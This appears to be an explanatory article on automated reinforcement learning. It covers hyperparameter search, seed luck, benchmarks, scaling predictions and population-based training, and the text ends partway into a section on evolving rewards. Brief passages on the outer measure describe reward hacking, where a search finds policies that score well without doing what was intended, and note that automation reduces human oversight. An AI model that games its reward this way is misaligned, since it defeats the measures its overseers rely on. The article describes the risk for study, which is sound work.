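# Automated reinforcement learning: how algorithms, settings and rewards come to be chosen by machine, and what this means for safety and oversight

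## What people must choose before reinforcement learning can start

Automated reinforcement learning, or AutoRL, is the branch of machine learning in which a search procedure makes the choices that people otherwise make when they set up and steer reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its scores. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, robots that walk and grasp, and more recently language models that solve mathematical problems and write code. Each time, somebody first had to decide what the program would perceive, how it would learn and what would earn it a good score, and these decisions can determine whether training works at all.

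### A four-legged example

The *Ant* task in Gymnasium, a library of training environments, has all the standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem. Its simulated robot has a torso and four legs, with eight hinges in total. The *agent* is the program that drives the hinges, and the *environment* is everything else, here a physics simulation of the body and the ground. Twenty times per simulated second, the agent receives an *observation*, a list of 105 numbers that give the height and tilt of the torso, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the contact forces. It responds with an *action*, a list of eight numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each hinge. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

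After each action the environment sends back a *reward*, which is a single number. The Ant's reward has four terms:

reward = 1 while healthy + forward speed − 0.5 × (sum of squared torques) − 0.0005 × (sum of squared contact forces)

Speed is in metres per second, and "healthy" means that the torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the Ant stops being healthy or after 1,000 steps, which is 50 simulated seconds. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The agent receives rewards but no instruction to walk, so it has to learn to walk from the higher return that walking brings.

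Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so every metre walked forward adds 20 to the return, whatever the speed. Staying healthy for a whole episode adds 1,000, as much as walking 50 metres. Full torque on all eight hinges subtracts 4 per step, four times what staying healthy adds. Somebody chose these weights, and anyone who uses the environment can change them.

### The decisions

*Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a 2022 survey of the field by Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, covers the decisions roughly in the order a practitioner makes them: the task, the algorithm, the shape of the neural network and the numerical settings.

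Defining the task includes deciding what the agent observes. The Ant's 105 numbers leave out its horizontal position, because a good gait should not depend on where the robot is. Seventy-eight of them describe contact forces, which the previous version of the environment omitted by default, leaving the same robot with 27 inputs. Defining the task also includes choosing the reward. For a robot arm learning to pick something up, the designer can reward only the finished job, which an untrained arm may never manage by accident, or also reward intermediate steps such as reaching the object. Parker-Holder and colleagues warn that such differences can decide whether training succeeds.

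People must then choose an algorithm, and DQN, PPO and SAC are among those that recur throughout the literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to predict the return that will follow each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. It suits games with a short list of moves but fits the Ant poorly, because the Ant's torques vary continuously. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and limits how far each update can shift the policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which learns from stored experience and maximises the randomness of the agent's actions along with the reward.

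GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) came out of work on language models, where the agent is the model, the action is the text it writes, and the reward comes from a *grader*, a program or another model that marks the answer. PPO needs a second network to estimate the policy's expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network: GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer in the group gets the same mark, the model learns nothing from the comparison. GRPO uses considerably less memory, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run it with far more answers per question than earlier methods used. Practitioners must therefore also choose the size of the group.

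Such numbers are *hyperparameters*: settings of the training procedure that ordinary training does not itself learn. Four of them matter most for what follows.

The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Training is very slow if the rate is too small, and the policy can get worse and never recover if it is too large.

The *discount* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, or five seconds in the Ant simulation, counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. At 0.9 it counts for less than three thousandths of one per cent, and the agent effectively ignores anything beyond the next second or so. Low discounts tend to speed up learning but risk producing short-sighted policies.

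The *entropy coefficient* sets the size of a bonus for randomness. If the bonus is too small, the agent can settle on one way of moving before trying others that might earn more reward, and if it is too large, the agent keeps moving erratically.

PPO and related algorithms have a *clipping range*, which limits how far the training objective rewards moving an action's probability away from its value under the old policy. If that value was 10 per cent and the clipping range is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 12 per cent when the action turned out well, and decreases below 8 per cent when it turned out badly. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured average normalised scores of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 for ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and −0.39 without any limit. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains language models on mathematics with a rule-based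 grader, and its form of GRPO still requires someone to choose a clipping range.

People must also choose the number of layers in the network, the amount of experience used per update, and code details that few papers report. A *configuration* is one complete set of choices, including the observations, the reward and every hyperparameter.

### Two nested problems

Parker-Holder and colleagues present AutoRL as a suite of methods that automate "a varying degree" of this pipeline. The scope is deliberately wide. A method that tunes only the learning rate qualifies, and so does one that invents a new learning algorithm. What unites them is a structure of two problems, one inside the other:

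$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c} F(\pi_c), \qquad \pi_c=\arg\max_{\pi} J_c(\pi)$$

Here $c$ is a configuration and $J_c$ is the expected return under the *training reward* that $c$ specifies. The right-hand problem is the *inner loop*, or ordinary training, which adjusts a policy $\pi$ to increase $J_c$ and outputs the trained policy $\pi_c$. The left-hand problem is the *outer loop*. It proposes a configuration, runs the inner loop, scores the trained policy with an *outer measure* $F$, and uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration. It stops when the budget runs out. Real training seldom finds the best possible policy, as the formula requires, so in practice $\pi_c$ stands for whatever policy the inner loop has reached when its own budget ends.

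The two quantities $F$ and $J_c$ can be the same. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that the most common outer measure is the original cumulative reward. Even then the two tend to differ slightly, because researchers usually train with a discount and evaluate without one. In other cases they differ widely and by design, for instance when the outer measure is performance on tasks absent from training, or how fast the finished policy runs.

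*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a language model designs the whole learning set-up, scores the Ant only by how many metres it has moved forward by the end of the episode. This outer measure, $F$, can rank two policies in the opposite order from the environment's standard reward, which is used for training. Under the standard reward, an Ant that stands still with its motors idle for all 1,000 steps collects 1,000 for survival and loses at most 39 to contact forces, so its return is at least 961, though it travels nowhere. An Ant that runs 20 metres in 25 seconds and then falls over collects 500 for survival and 400 for distance, less the cost of its torques, so its return is below 900. If the inner loop settled on standing still, it would have a respectable return, and only $F$ would show the failure.

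If the outer loop can rewrite the reward, $F$ must be defined separately from $J_c$. Otherwise the search could raise $F$ just by proposing a reward of a million points per step. For the same reason, returns under different rewards can't be used to compare policies. Jin and colleagues therefore fix their evaluator before the search begins and apply it to every candidate.

A person normally writes $F$, even for systems that automate almost everything else. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese technology company Meituan that shares the field's name. Its language-model agents monitor a training run and can change the reward, the learning formula or the selection of data while it continues. Researchers supply the starting model, the data, the objectives and the budget, and the evaluation protocol stays fixed throughout. But a measure written by a person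 can still leave out things that matter. Metres travelled, for example, doesn't measure whether a gait would shake a real robot to pieces. A strong search may also find policies that score well on $F$ without doing what its writer intended, a failure known as reward hacking.

### Why this is harder than tuning other kinds of machine learning

Most machine learning is *supervised*, meaning that the program learns from a fixed collection of examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs. Engineers tune hyperparameters there too, and automatic methods for doing so are well established. The program trains on the same examples under every candidate setting, no matter how badly the previous candidate did.

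In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data. An Ant that falls over in the first second gathers plenty of experience of falling and none of walking, and its next update can draw only on that experience. A poor setting therefore harms both the update and the data collected afterward. Tang and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in language model training, where each change to the model changes the answers it writes and therefore the signal for the next update.

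Chance also matters more. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random events of a run: the initial weights of the network, the small disturbances at the start of each episode, and the exploratory actions. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different results, and Parker-Holder and colleagues observe that even a perfect set-up will occasionally fail completely. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a configuration. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) warns that an automated search may select configurations that look strong largely by luck.

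The best settings also change during training. In *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) measured how performance depended on the settings at several points during training, for DQN, PPO and SAC on small control tasks, and found that this relationship changed strongly over time. Averaging over a whole run can hide such changes. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the example of a setting for which high values are best early in training and low values are best late. On average, the setting appears to have almost no effect, although it matters a great deal both early and late.

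For these reasons, trying every combination of settings takes a lot of computation. A search over six settings, say the learning rate, the discount, the entropy coefficient, the clipping range, the batch size and the width of the network, with three values for each, covers 3⁶ = 729 configurations. With five seeds per configuration, it needs 3,645 complete training runs. At five million steps per run, a length that Jin and colleagues use for the Ant, a simulated robot that learns to walk, the runs would total almost 29 years of simulated time. A seventh setting would triple the number of runs. Letting the original six settings change once, halfway through training, would give 531,441 possible schedules and require more than 2.6 million runs.

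Dropping the extra seeds would save computation but make the results unreliable. If all 729 configurations were equally mediocre and one run in twenty looked excellent by chance, the search would turn up about 36 false winners. The grid so far also contains only numbers. Nobody can list every possible reward or learning formula, so a search over those must propose candidates as well as test them. Grid search was still the most common method in reinforcement learning when Parker-Holder and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, though usually over far fewer values than these.

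For most of the field's history, these choices have depended on a person's experience and patience, and there is a fairly strong case against relying on either. Parker-Holder and colleagues call manual tuning "tedious and error-prone", and human errors appear in the change log of the Ant, an environment that researchers use to compare algorithms. Until the current version, the code gave the robot the survival point even on steps when it was unhealthy. In some older set-ups the contact forces always came out as zero, so one term of the reward had no effect.

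Before an automated search can start, someone must still write $F$, decide which values and which kinds of reward the search may try, and set the number of seeds and the budget. Refaei Afshar and colleagues caution that layers of automation bring their own hyperparameters, which "may shift manual effort rather than eliminate it", and that growing automation reduces human oversight. A mistake in $F$ misdirects every run in the search, whereas a mistake in a hand-set learning rate spoils one training run. Automation may therefore move error-prone judgement to a few decisions that fewer people examine, rather than remove it from reinforcement learning.

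## Searching for fixed settings, from hand tuning to fair tests, 2017 to 2026

The simplest form of AutoRL searches for one good configuration and keeps it fixed throughout training. Much of the case for it rests on studies, the first in 2017, that measured how much results depended on choices researchers made by hand and often left out of their papers.

### Results that depended on details

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained four common baseline algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots. These included the Hopper, a single leg that hops, and the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions. They began with default settings, changed one thing at a time and trained every version with five random seeds. On the HalfCheetah, PPO earned an average return of 2,201 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units,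 but −1,180 when the layers had 400 and 300 units, a size that other papers commonly used. The same change cut its return on the Hopper from 2,790 to 61. But another algorithm, DDPG, did better on the HalfCheetah with the larger network, so researchers could not settle on one size for everything.

Results also depended on the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, with the same hyperparameters and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the HalfCheetah task. Researchers could therefore make a new algorithm look better against TRPO by choosing the weakest implementation for the comparison.

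They also ran TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard statistical test comparing the two learning curves gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally read as strong evidence that the curves came from different algorithms. Because this was only one grouping of ten runs, it shows that averages over five seeds can differ this much, but not how often they do. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

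*GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training system built on the Gazebo robot simulator, has an unusually clean measurement of the same effect. On a hovering task, five runs with the same seed ended with identical networks and a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, worked on a far larger scale, training more than 250,000 agents. They collected over 50 choices from papers and popular code, and wrote a single program in which a user could set them all. When they first drew all the choices at random, the agents learned very little, because one badly scaled setting is enough to prevent learning and with 50 settings there is nearly always one. This problem matters for any automatic search. So they started from a configuration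 already known to work, close to a standard version of PPO, sorted the choices into eight groups that seemed likely to interact, and varied one group at a time. They trained each configuration with three seeds and used the median as its score.

One of the largest effects came from the size of the initial weights in the policy network's last layer, a choice that papers rarely mention. Making these weights much smaller keeps the robot's first actions close to zero whatever it observes, and this raised performance on the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged walker, by 66 per cent. Other choices helped on some robots and hurt on others. Rescaling the targets of the network that predicts returns was crucial on the HalfCheetah and the Humanoid, but it made results significantly worse on Walker2d, another two-legged robot. No single list of settings could be best for all of them, which is a good reason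 to search again for each task.

### Three ways to run the outer loop

In *random search*, a person gives each setting a range, such as 0.00001 to 0.01 for the learning rate. The program draws a random value for each setting, trains a policy, scores it with the outer measure, then repeats with new values. When the budget runs out, it returns the configuration with the best score.

Random search usually works better than a grid. The grid of 729 configurations described earlier tries only three learning rates, while 729 random draws try 729 learning rates and as many values of every other continuous setting. That helps when a few settings account for most of the difference in performance and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues found in *ARLBench* (2024) that on most tasks only two to four settings had an importance of 5 per cent or more, and that these settings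 differed from task to task. Sixty random draws also have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one configuration from the best 5 per cent of the space (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), however many settings there are. How good that best 5 per cent is depends on the ranges searched.

Random search makes no use of its earlier results. *Bayesian optimisation* does, by repeating four steps:

1. Train and score a configuration.
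2. Fit a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any untried configuration and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, small near configurations already tried and large far from them.
3. Calculate for the untried configurations how much each can be expected to improve on the best result so far.
4. Try the one with the highest expected improvement next.

If $f(\theta)$ is the unknown score of configuration $\theta$ and $f^*$ is the score to beat, the expected improvement is

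$$EI(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(\theta)-f^*,\,0\}\big]$$

Suppose the best win rate of a game-playing program so far is 55 per cent. The model predicts 56 per cent for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 52 per cent for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 1.08 points for A and 1.19 for B. The search tries B because, although B will probably do worse than A, it has a greater chance of beating the current best by a wide margin.

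DeepMind used this method throughout the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chose its moves by combining neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, describe tuning the settings of that search, between three and ten at a time. They did not use the method to tune the training of the networks, because the team already had fairly reliable ways to do that. They scored each candidate by the share of games it won against a fixed version of the program, so an untuned copy would score 50 per cent. In two rounds of development before the match, tuning raised the score to 63.2 and 64.4 per cent. Tuning how AlphaGo divided its thinking time gave 66.5 per cent against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move.

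The best values were often far from those that people had set by hand. Many settings also depended on one another, so nobody could have reached the best combination by adjusting them one at a time. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation to set the hyperparameters of AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero reused them.

The gain over hand tuning is clear, but the saving in computation is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues first tried a grid, with 1,000 games for each value of each setting. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 30,000 games, or 8.3 days on 400 graphics processors (GPUs). With Bayesian optimisation they played only 50 games per configuration, so 200 configurations would take 10,000 games. Part of that saving comes from accepting noisier scores, since the standard error of a win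 rate near 50 per cent is about 7 percentage points after 50 games and 1.6 after 1,000. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with random search over the same number of games, so it is unclear how much the statistical model contributed.

Random search and Bayesian optimisation, in their basic forms, train every configuration to the end. *Successive halving* stops the weak ones early. Suppose 27 configurations each get one twenty-seventh of a full run. The best nine continue to one ninth of a run, the best three to one third, and the best one to the end. (Despite the name, searches commonly keep a third rather than half.) The whole search takes as much training as three full runs, one ninth of what training all 27 to the end would take.

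The method relies on early scores being a good guide to final ones. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found some support for this on small control tasks and simulated robots. When results were averaged over seeds, good configurations tended to learn quickly and bad ones tended to fail early. The ranking was much less predictable on single seeds. Hyperband reduces the risk of discarding slow starters by running several such tournaments with first rounds of different lengths, and DEHB adds an evolutionary step that builds new configurations from good earlier ones.

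### Winners by luck

Lucky runs can mislead all of these methods, just as they can mislead a grid search. Suppose a search compares 50 configurations that are all equally good. Each has a true score of 100, and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With one seed per configuration, the winner therefore appears to score

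100 + 2.25 × 20 = 145

With five seeds each, the averages scatter by only 20/√5 ≈ 8.9, and the winner appears to score about 120. That takes 250 runs instead of 50, and the whole advantage is still due to chance. Using 20 seeds each would lower the winner's apparent score to 110 but take 1,000 runs. Training the winner again on 20 new seeds takes only 20 more runs and gives a result close to 100.

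The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between algorithms. If a researcher tries 50 configurations of a new algorithm and five of an old one, with a single seed each, the best scores will be about 145 and 123 even if the algorithms are equally good. The AlphaGo team faced the same risk. If 200 equally strong versions each played 50 games, the luckiest would win about 69 per cent of its games, which is higher than any of the win rates above. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by recommending the configuration with the highest *predicted* win rate, which is based on the results of neighbouring configurations as well as its own.

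In practice the drop can be much worse than in the example with equal configurations. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up, with the equivalent of ten full runs per search. They then trained the winning configurations again on new seeds. Scores here are roughly the number of steps needed, so lower is better:

| Search method | Seeds per configuration | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
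|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 5 | 89 | 117 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| DEHB | 10 | 156 | 465 |

DEHB found the configuration with the best score on its tuning seeds, but the results on new seeds were far worse than those of random search. If the configurations had been equally good, the winner would only have fallen back to the average. A likely explanation is that some configurations are more erratic than others. Eimer and colleagues saw some of the best single runs come from unstable configurations that did poorly on most seeds. A search that selects for the best score seen will tend to favour those configurations, and a stronger search will find more of them.

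Extra seeds did not reliably solve the problem. They helped random search up to a point but did not help DEHB, and Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring on many seeds makes the search harder. The results also vary a lot between repeated searches, so the exact order in the table deserves little weight. Eimer's team advises using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and reporting both. Supervised learning has a standard tool for choosing hyperparameters, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that reinforcement learning has no equally general method.

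### Automatic tuning against hand tuning

Eimer and colleagues also compared automatic searches with published settings that other researchers had tuned by hand. They used PPO on three simulated robots, including the Ant, and the IDAAC algorithm on three video games from the Procgen collection. They gave each search a budget of 16 or 64 full runs, then tested the winning configuration on ten new seeds.

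DEHB did better than the hand-tuned settings on both sets of tasks and with both budgets. With 64 runs, its average rank was 1.0, against 1.3 for hand tuning. Random search did worse than hand tuning, and its ranks were no better with the larger budget. On the robots, it overfitted to the tuning seeds. The result therefore favours DEHB rather than automation in general. The margin is also small, because with three tasks in each set, a difference of a third in average rank amounts to one place on one task.

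The claimed saving in runs is large. The researchers who built IDAAC used 810 runs to tune it, more than twelve times the 64 runs in the larger automatic budget. The factor is smaller if each of those 64 runs stands for a configuration trained on all five of the seeds that Eimer and colleagues used for tuning. One search then takes 320 trainings, which is still less than half of 810. For the robots, the saving cannot be calculated, because the paper that supplied the hand-tuned settings did not report how they were found.

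Neither figure includes the work of deciding what to search. The automatic methods ran on code that others had already got working, within ranges that Eimer and colleagues had chosen. Without narrowed ranges, Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that random draws from their full list of choices produced almost no learning. A newcomer with an unfamiliar task would first have to find workable ranges, and the runs that failed along the way should count as part of the search.

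Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning as many settings as possible, because a bad value for almost any of them can spoil a run. The worst value of a setting came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of the 126 cases they examined. But each added setting needs a range, which somebody has to get right. If people narrow the ranges using earlier experiments on the same task, the automatic search gets credit for what those experiments found.

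### Making fair tests affordable

To find the best search method, researchers have to repeat whole searches on many tasks, and each search takes dozens of training runs. Few had the computing resources to do this. *AutoRL-Bench 1.0*, an early attempt at a common test, attributed the field's slow progress to these computing demands and to experiments too different to compare.

Shala, Arango and colleagues (2024), in *HPO-RL-Bench*, made search methods easier to compare by doing the training in advance. They took six algorithms and 22 environments, trained with every combination of the hyperparameter values they had selected, using several seeds, and stored the results. A search method can then look up a configuration's result in a table instead of training it, so a comparison that would have taken weeks of computation takes almost none. But a table can hold only so many combinations. Becktepe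 and colleagues point out that this one covers at most three hyperparameters per algorithm, while real users may face 10 to 13, which means the hardest part of the problem has already been solved by hand.

*ARLBench* keeps the larger search spaces but reduces the compute needed for training. Becktepe and colleagues first ran DQN, PPO and SAC on up to 21 environments each, with 256 configurations for each algorithm and environment pair and ten seeds per configuration. These runs, more than 100,000 in total, took 32,588 GPU-hours. They then looked for a small group of environments whose results would predict a configuration's average rank across the full set. Five environments each were enough for PPO and DQN, and four for SAC, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.95.

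Testing one search method with a budget of 32 configurations and ten seeds now takes 937 GPU-hours, compared with 8,163 using a popular code library on the full set of environments. More than half of that improvement comes from faster code and the rest from using fewer environments. This mainly helps researchers who compare search methods. Someone tuning one robot also benefits from the faster code but still has to carry out every run.

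Becktepe and colleagues tried four search methods on the benchmark, and the more sophisticated ones had less of an advantage than might be expected. SMAC, a well-developed tool for Bayesian optimisation, normally beats random search in supervised learning. On this benchmark, SMAC and a version that also uses Hyperband shared the best average, but only because both did better on DQN. Random search was about as good on SAC, and no method clearly stood out on PPO.

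Becktepe and colleagues suspect that the reason is how abruptly scores can change from one configuration to the next. For DQN on a simple balancing task, they found configurations with high returns right beside others that nearly failed, which makes it hard for a model to predict one from the other. They conclude that standard tuning packages will not be enough for every reinforcement learning task. A year earlier, Eimer and colleagues had come to nearly the opposite view, after seeing performance change fairly smoothly as they varied individual settings. Both can be right about what they measured, since performance can change smoothly with each setting alone but abruptly when several change together. Random search is a sensible baseline for someone choosing a method today, and a more elaborate method should have to beat it on new seeds with the same budget.

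Scoring conventions still differ from paper to paper, even on shared tasks. *ULTHO* (2025), which presents a tuning method for PPO that uses little compute, reports the score at the end of training for its own method, but the highest score reached at any point for competitors that need several training runs. The two sets of scores therefore measure different things, and the difference favors the competitors, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

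### Predicting large language-model runs

All of these methods require training the same system dozens of times. With large language models, a single run may use up most of the budget, so researchers have tried to use shorter or smaller runs to predict how a configuration will perform in a full run.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems from the same collection that they had kept out of training. To the share of correct answers $R$ after an amount of computation $C$, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

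$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises. If $B$ = 2, for example, a run has made 90 per cent of its gain by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Two configurations can have different ceilings or approach the same ceiling at different speeds, and a single score taken early in training can't distinguish these cases.

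Khatri and colleagues used these curves to choose the parts of their recipe, ScaleRL. They compared options such as the learning formula and the way to filter out problems that have become too easy, mostly in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They then combined the best options and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. A choice that seems decisive in one recipe can matter much less in another, so ranking options separately may not find the best combination.

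For the final test, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, let the run continue to 100,000, and found that the result closely followed the prediction. With a larger model, a prediction from the first 16,000 hours held up to 45,000. This is impressive because this kind of training is known to be unstable. Still, each prediction was for the rest of the same run, and could be made only after a third or a half of that run was complete. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes may be chance.

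ScaleRL also relied on people, not an automatic search, to list the options, decide the order in which to compare them and pick the winners. If the 400,000 hours include the final run, the comparisons took about three times as many hours as that run. They can be worthwhile if others reuse the recipe, but a team that needs only one model would not save any computing time by repeating the study.

The curves can help a search avoid a mistake that successive halving risks, which is dropping settings that start slowly but end up better. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches can look better early on and fall behind later. They also saw runs with small batches stop improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so even a correct prediction of the measured score may not show how well a model does on what its users care about.

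Studies from 2026 have found limits to such predictions. Khatri and colleagues compared options first by their ceiling $A$, which is hard to estimate early. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably from runs that stop before the curve flattens. Most of the runs in that study stopped before then, so the researchers fitted a simpler formula to the early part of the curve without estimating a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on other language models and found that the predictions' reliability varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

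Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, came closer to replacing the search, though with games rather than language models. The Google DeepMind team trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, at seven levels of computation. At each level they tried seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes. The best batch size grew with computation by a simple rule, $B^{*}(C)=aC^{d}$. In Starpilot $d$ was 0.39, so the best batch size grew about two and a half times with each tenfold increase in computation. The best learning rate hardly changed.

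Zheng and colleagues fitted the rules on smaller runs and used them to choose settings for runs with ten times as much computation. In Starpilot the predicted settings gave an average return of 32.02, against 32.3 for the best settings found by a full grid search at that size. In Craftax the figures were 63.46 and 64.76. The true gaps may be even smaller, since the best result in a large noisy grid is partly due to luck. To reduce the effect of luck when fitting the rules, they resampled their seeds many times and used all the configurations that came out on top, rather than a single winner.

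Zheng and colleagues then used the finished rules to train a Craftax agent on 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a hundred times as many as in their largest grid runs, and set a record of 54.0 per cent on the game's benchmark. But finding the rules also took a lot of computation. The largest grid had 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 configurations at 10¹⁷ operations each. If all of them had five seeds, that grid used about ten times as much computation as the record run. The rules therefore save computation only for someone who goes on to train much larger agents, or many of them, on the same game. People also can't assume that such rules exist for a new task. In Craftax the smallest runs did not fit the pattern, and the researchers left them out of the fit. They argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

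## Changing the settings while the agent trains, 2017 to 2026

A search for fixed settings finds values that stay the same throughout a training run, but some settings have no single value that works well from start to finish. In an invented game of 20 moves, each move offers four options, only one of which is right, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. The agent picks the option it currently favours, except that with probability ε it picks one of the four at random. Early in training it favours many wrong options, and only a random pick can reveal the right one. At any given move this takes about 13 tries on average if ε is 0.3, and about 400 if ε is 0.01. Once the agent has learned all 20 moves, random picks only do harm. It then completes 0.6 per cent of its attempts with ε at 0.3, and 86 per cent with ε at 0.01. A fixed compromise of 0.1 is poor at both stages, with about 40 tries needed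 to find a right option early on and 21 per cent of attempts completed later. Starting with a high ε and lowering it as the agent learns works better.

People often write such schedules by hand, for example a learning rate that falls steadily, but they have to guess in advance how fast the agent will learn. Comparing many schedules in full training runs multiplies the computation needed for a search that already takes a lot. Since 2017 researchers have developed two ways of finding a schedule during the training run. Population-based training runs many agents side by side and copies the ones that are doing well. Meta-gradient methods need only one agent, and calculate how a small change in a setting would have altered its latest update.

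### Copying the better agents

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the population method, usually shortened to PBT. In their reinforcement learning experiments it worked roughly as follows:

1. Start between 10 and 80 agents with random weights, and draw each agent's settings at random from ranges that a person has chosen.
2. Train every agent for a while, between one and ten million steps.
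3. Score each agent with the outer measure, here its average return over the last ten episodes.
4. Overwrite each agent in the bottom fifth with the weights and settings of a random agent from the top fifth.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Go back to step 2, and return the best agent when the budget runs out.

Here is one round with four agents and invented numbers. Each agent is a simulated Ant that has trained for a million steps. The outer measure is metres walked, and only the worst agent copies the best.

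| Agent | Learning rate | Entropy coefficient | Metres | Action | New learning rate | New entropy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 12 | continue | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 31 | continue | 0.0003 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 22 | continue | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.0030 | 0.010 | 4 | copy B, then change settings | 0.00036 | 0.016 |

D now has B's weights, so it walks as well as B, but it continues training with slightly different settings. Suppose that after another million steps A reaches 15 metres, C 30, B 38 and D 43. A now copies D, and the procedure slightly changes the copied settings. If D's policy is the best at the end, it will have trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 for its first million steps, as B's policy, and 0.00036 for its second million. Nobody specified that sequence, and the program never compared it as a whole with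 any other. D's five-metre lead over B may also have been luck.

With enough machines, the search takes about as long as a single training run, but it uses as much computation as training every agent. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore compared PBT with a random search that had the same number of agents and training steps. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks, the best of 40 agents averaged 106 per cent of human performance with PBT and 93 per cent with random search. PBT also scored higher on four Atari games (181 per cent against 147) and on six small StarCraft II tasks (39 per cent against 36).

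Copying weights without changing the settings produced part of the gain, but doing both worked best. Using the settings PBT had reached by the end of one run throughout a new run gave worse results than full PBT, so the changes over time mattered as well as the final values. Populations of ten or fewer agents gave erratic and often poorer results, while populations of 20 to 40 brought consistent improvements.

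### Evolving the reward along with the settings

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to rewards as well as numerical settings in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019). They trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. An agent takes 4,500 actions per game, so a reward for winning alone gives very little information about which actions helped, and agents trained on that reward learned nothing.

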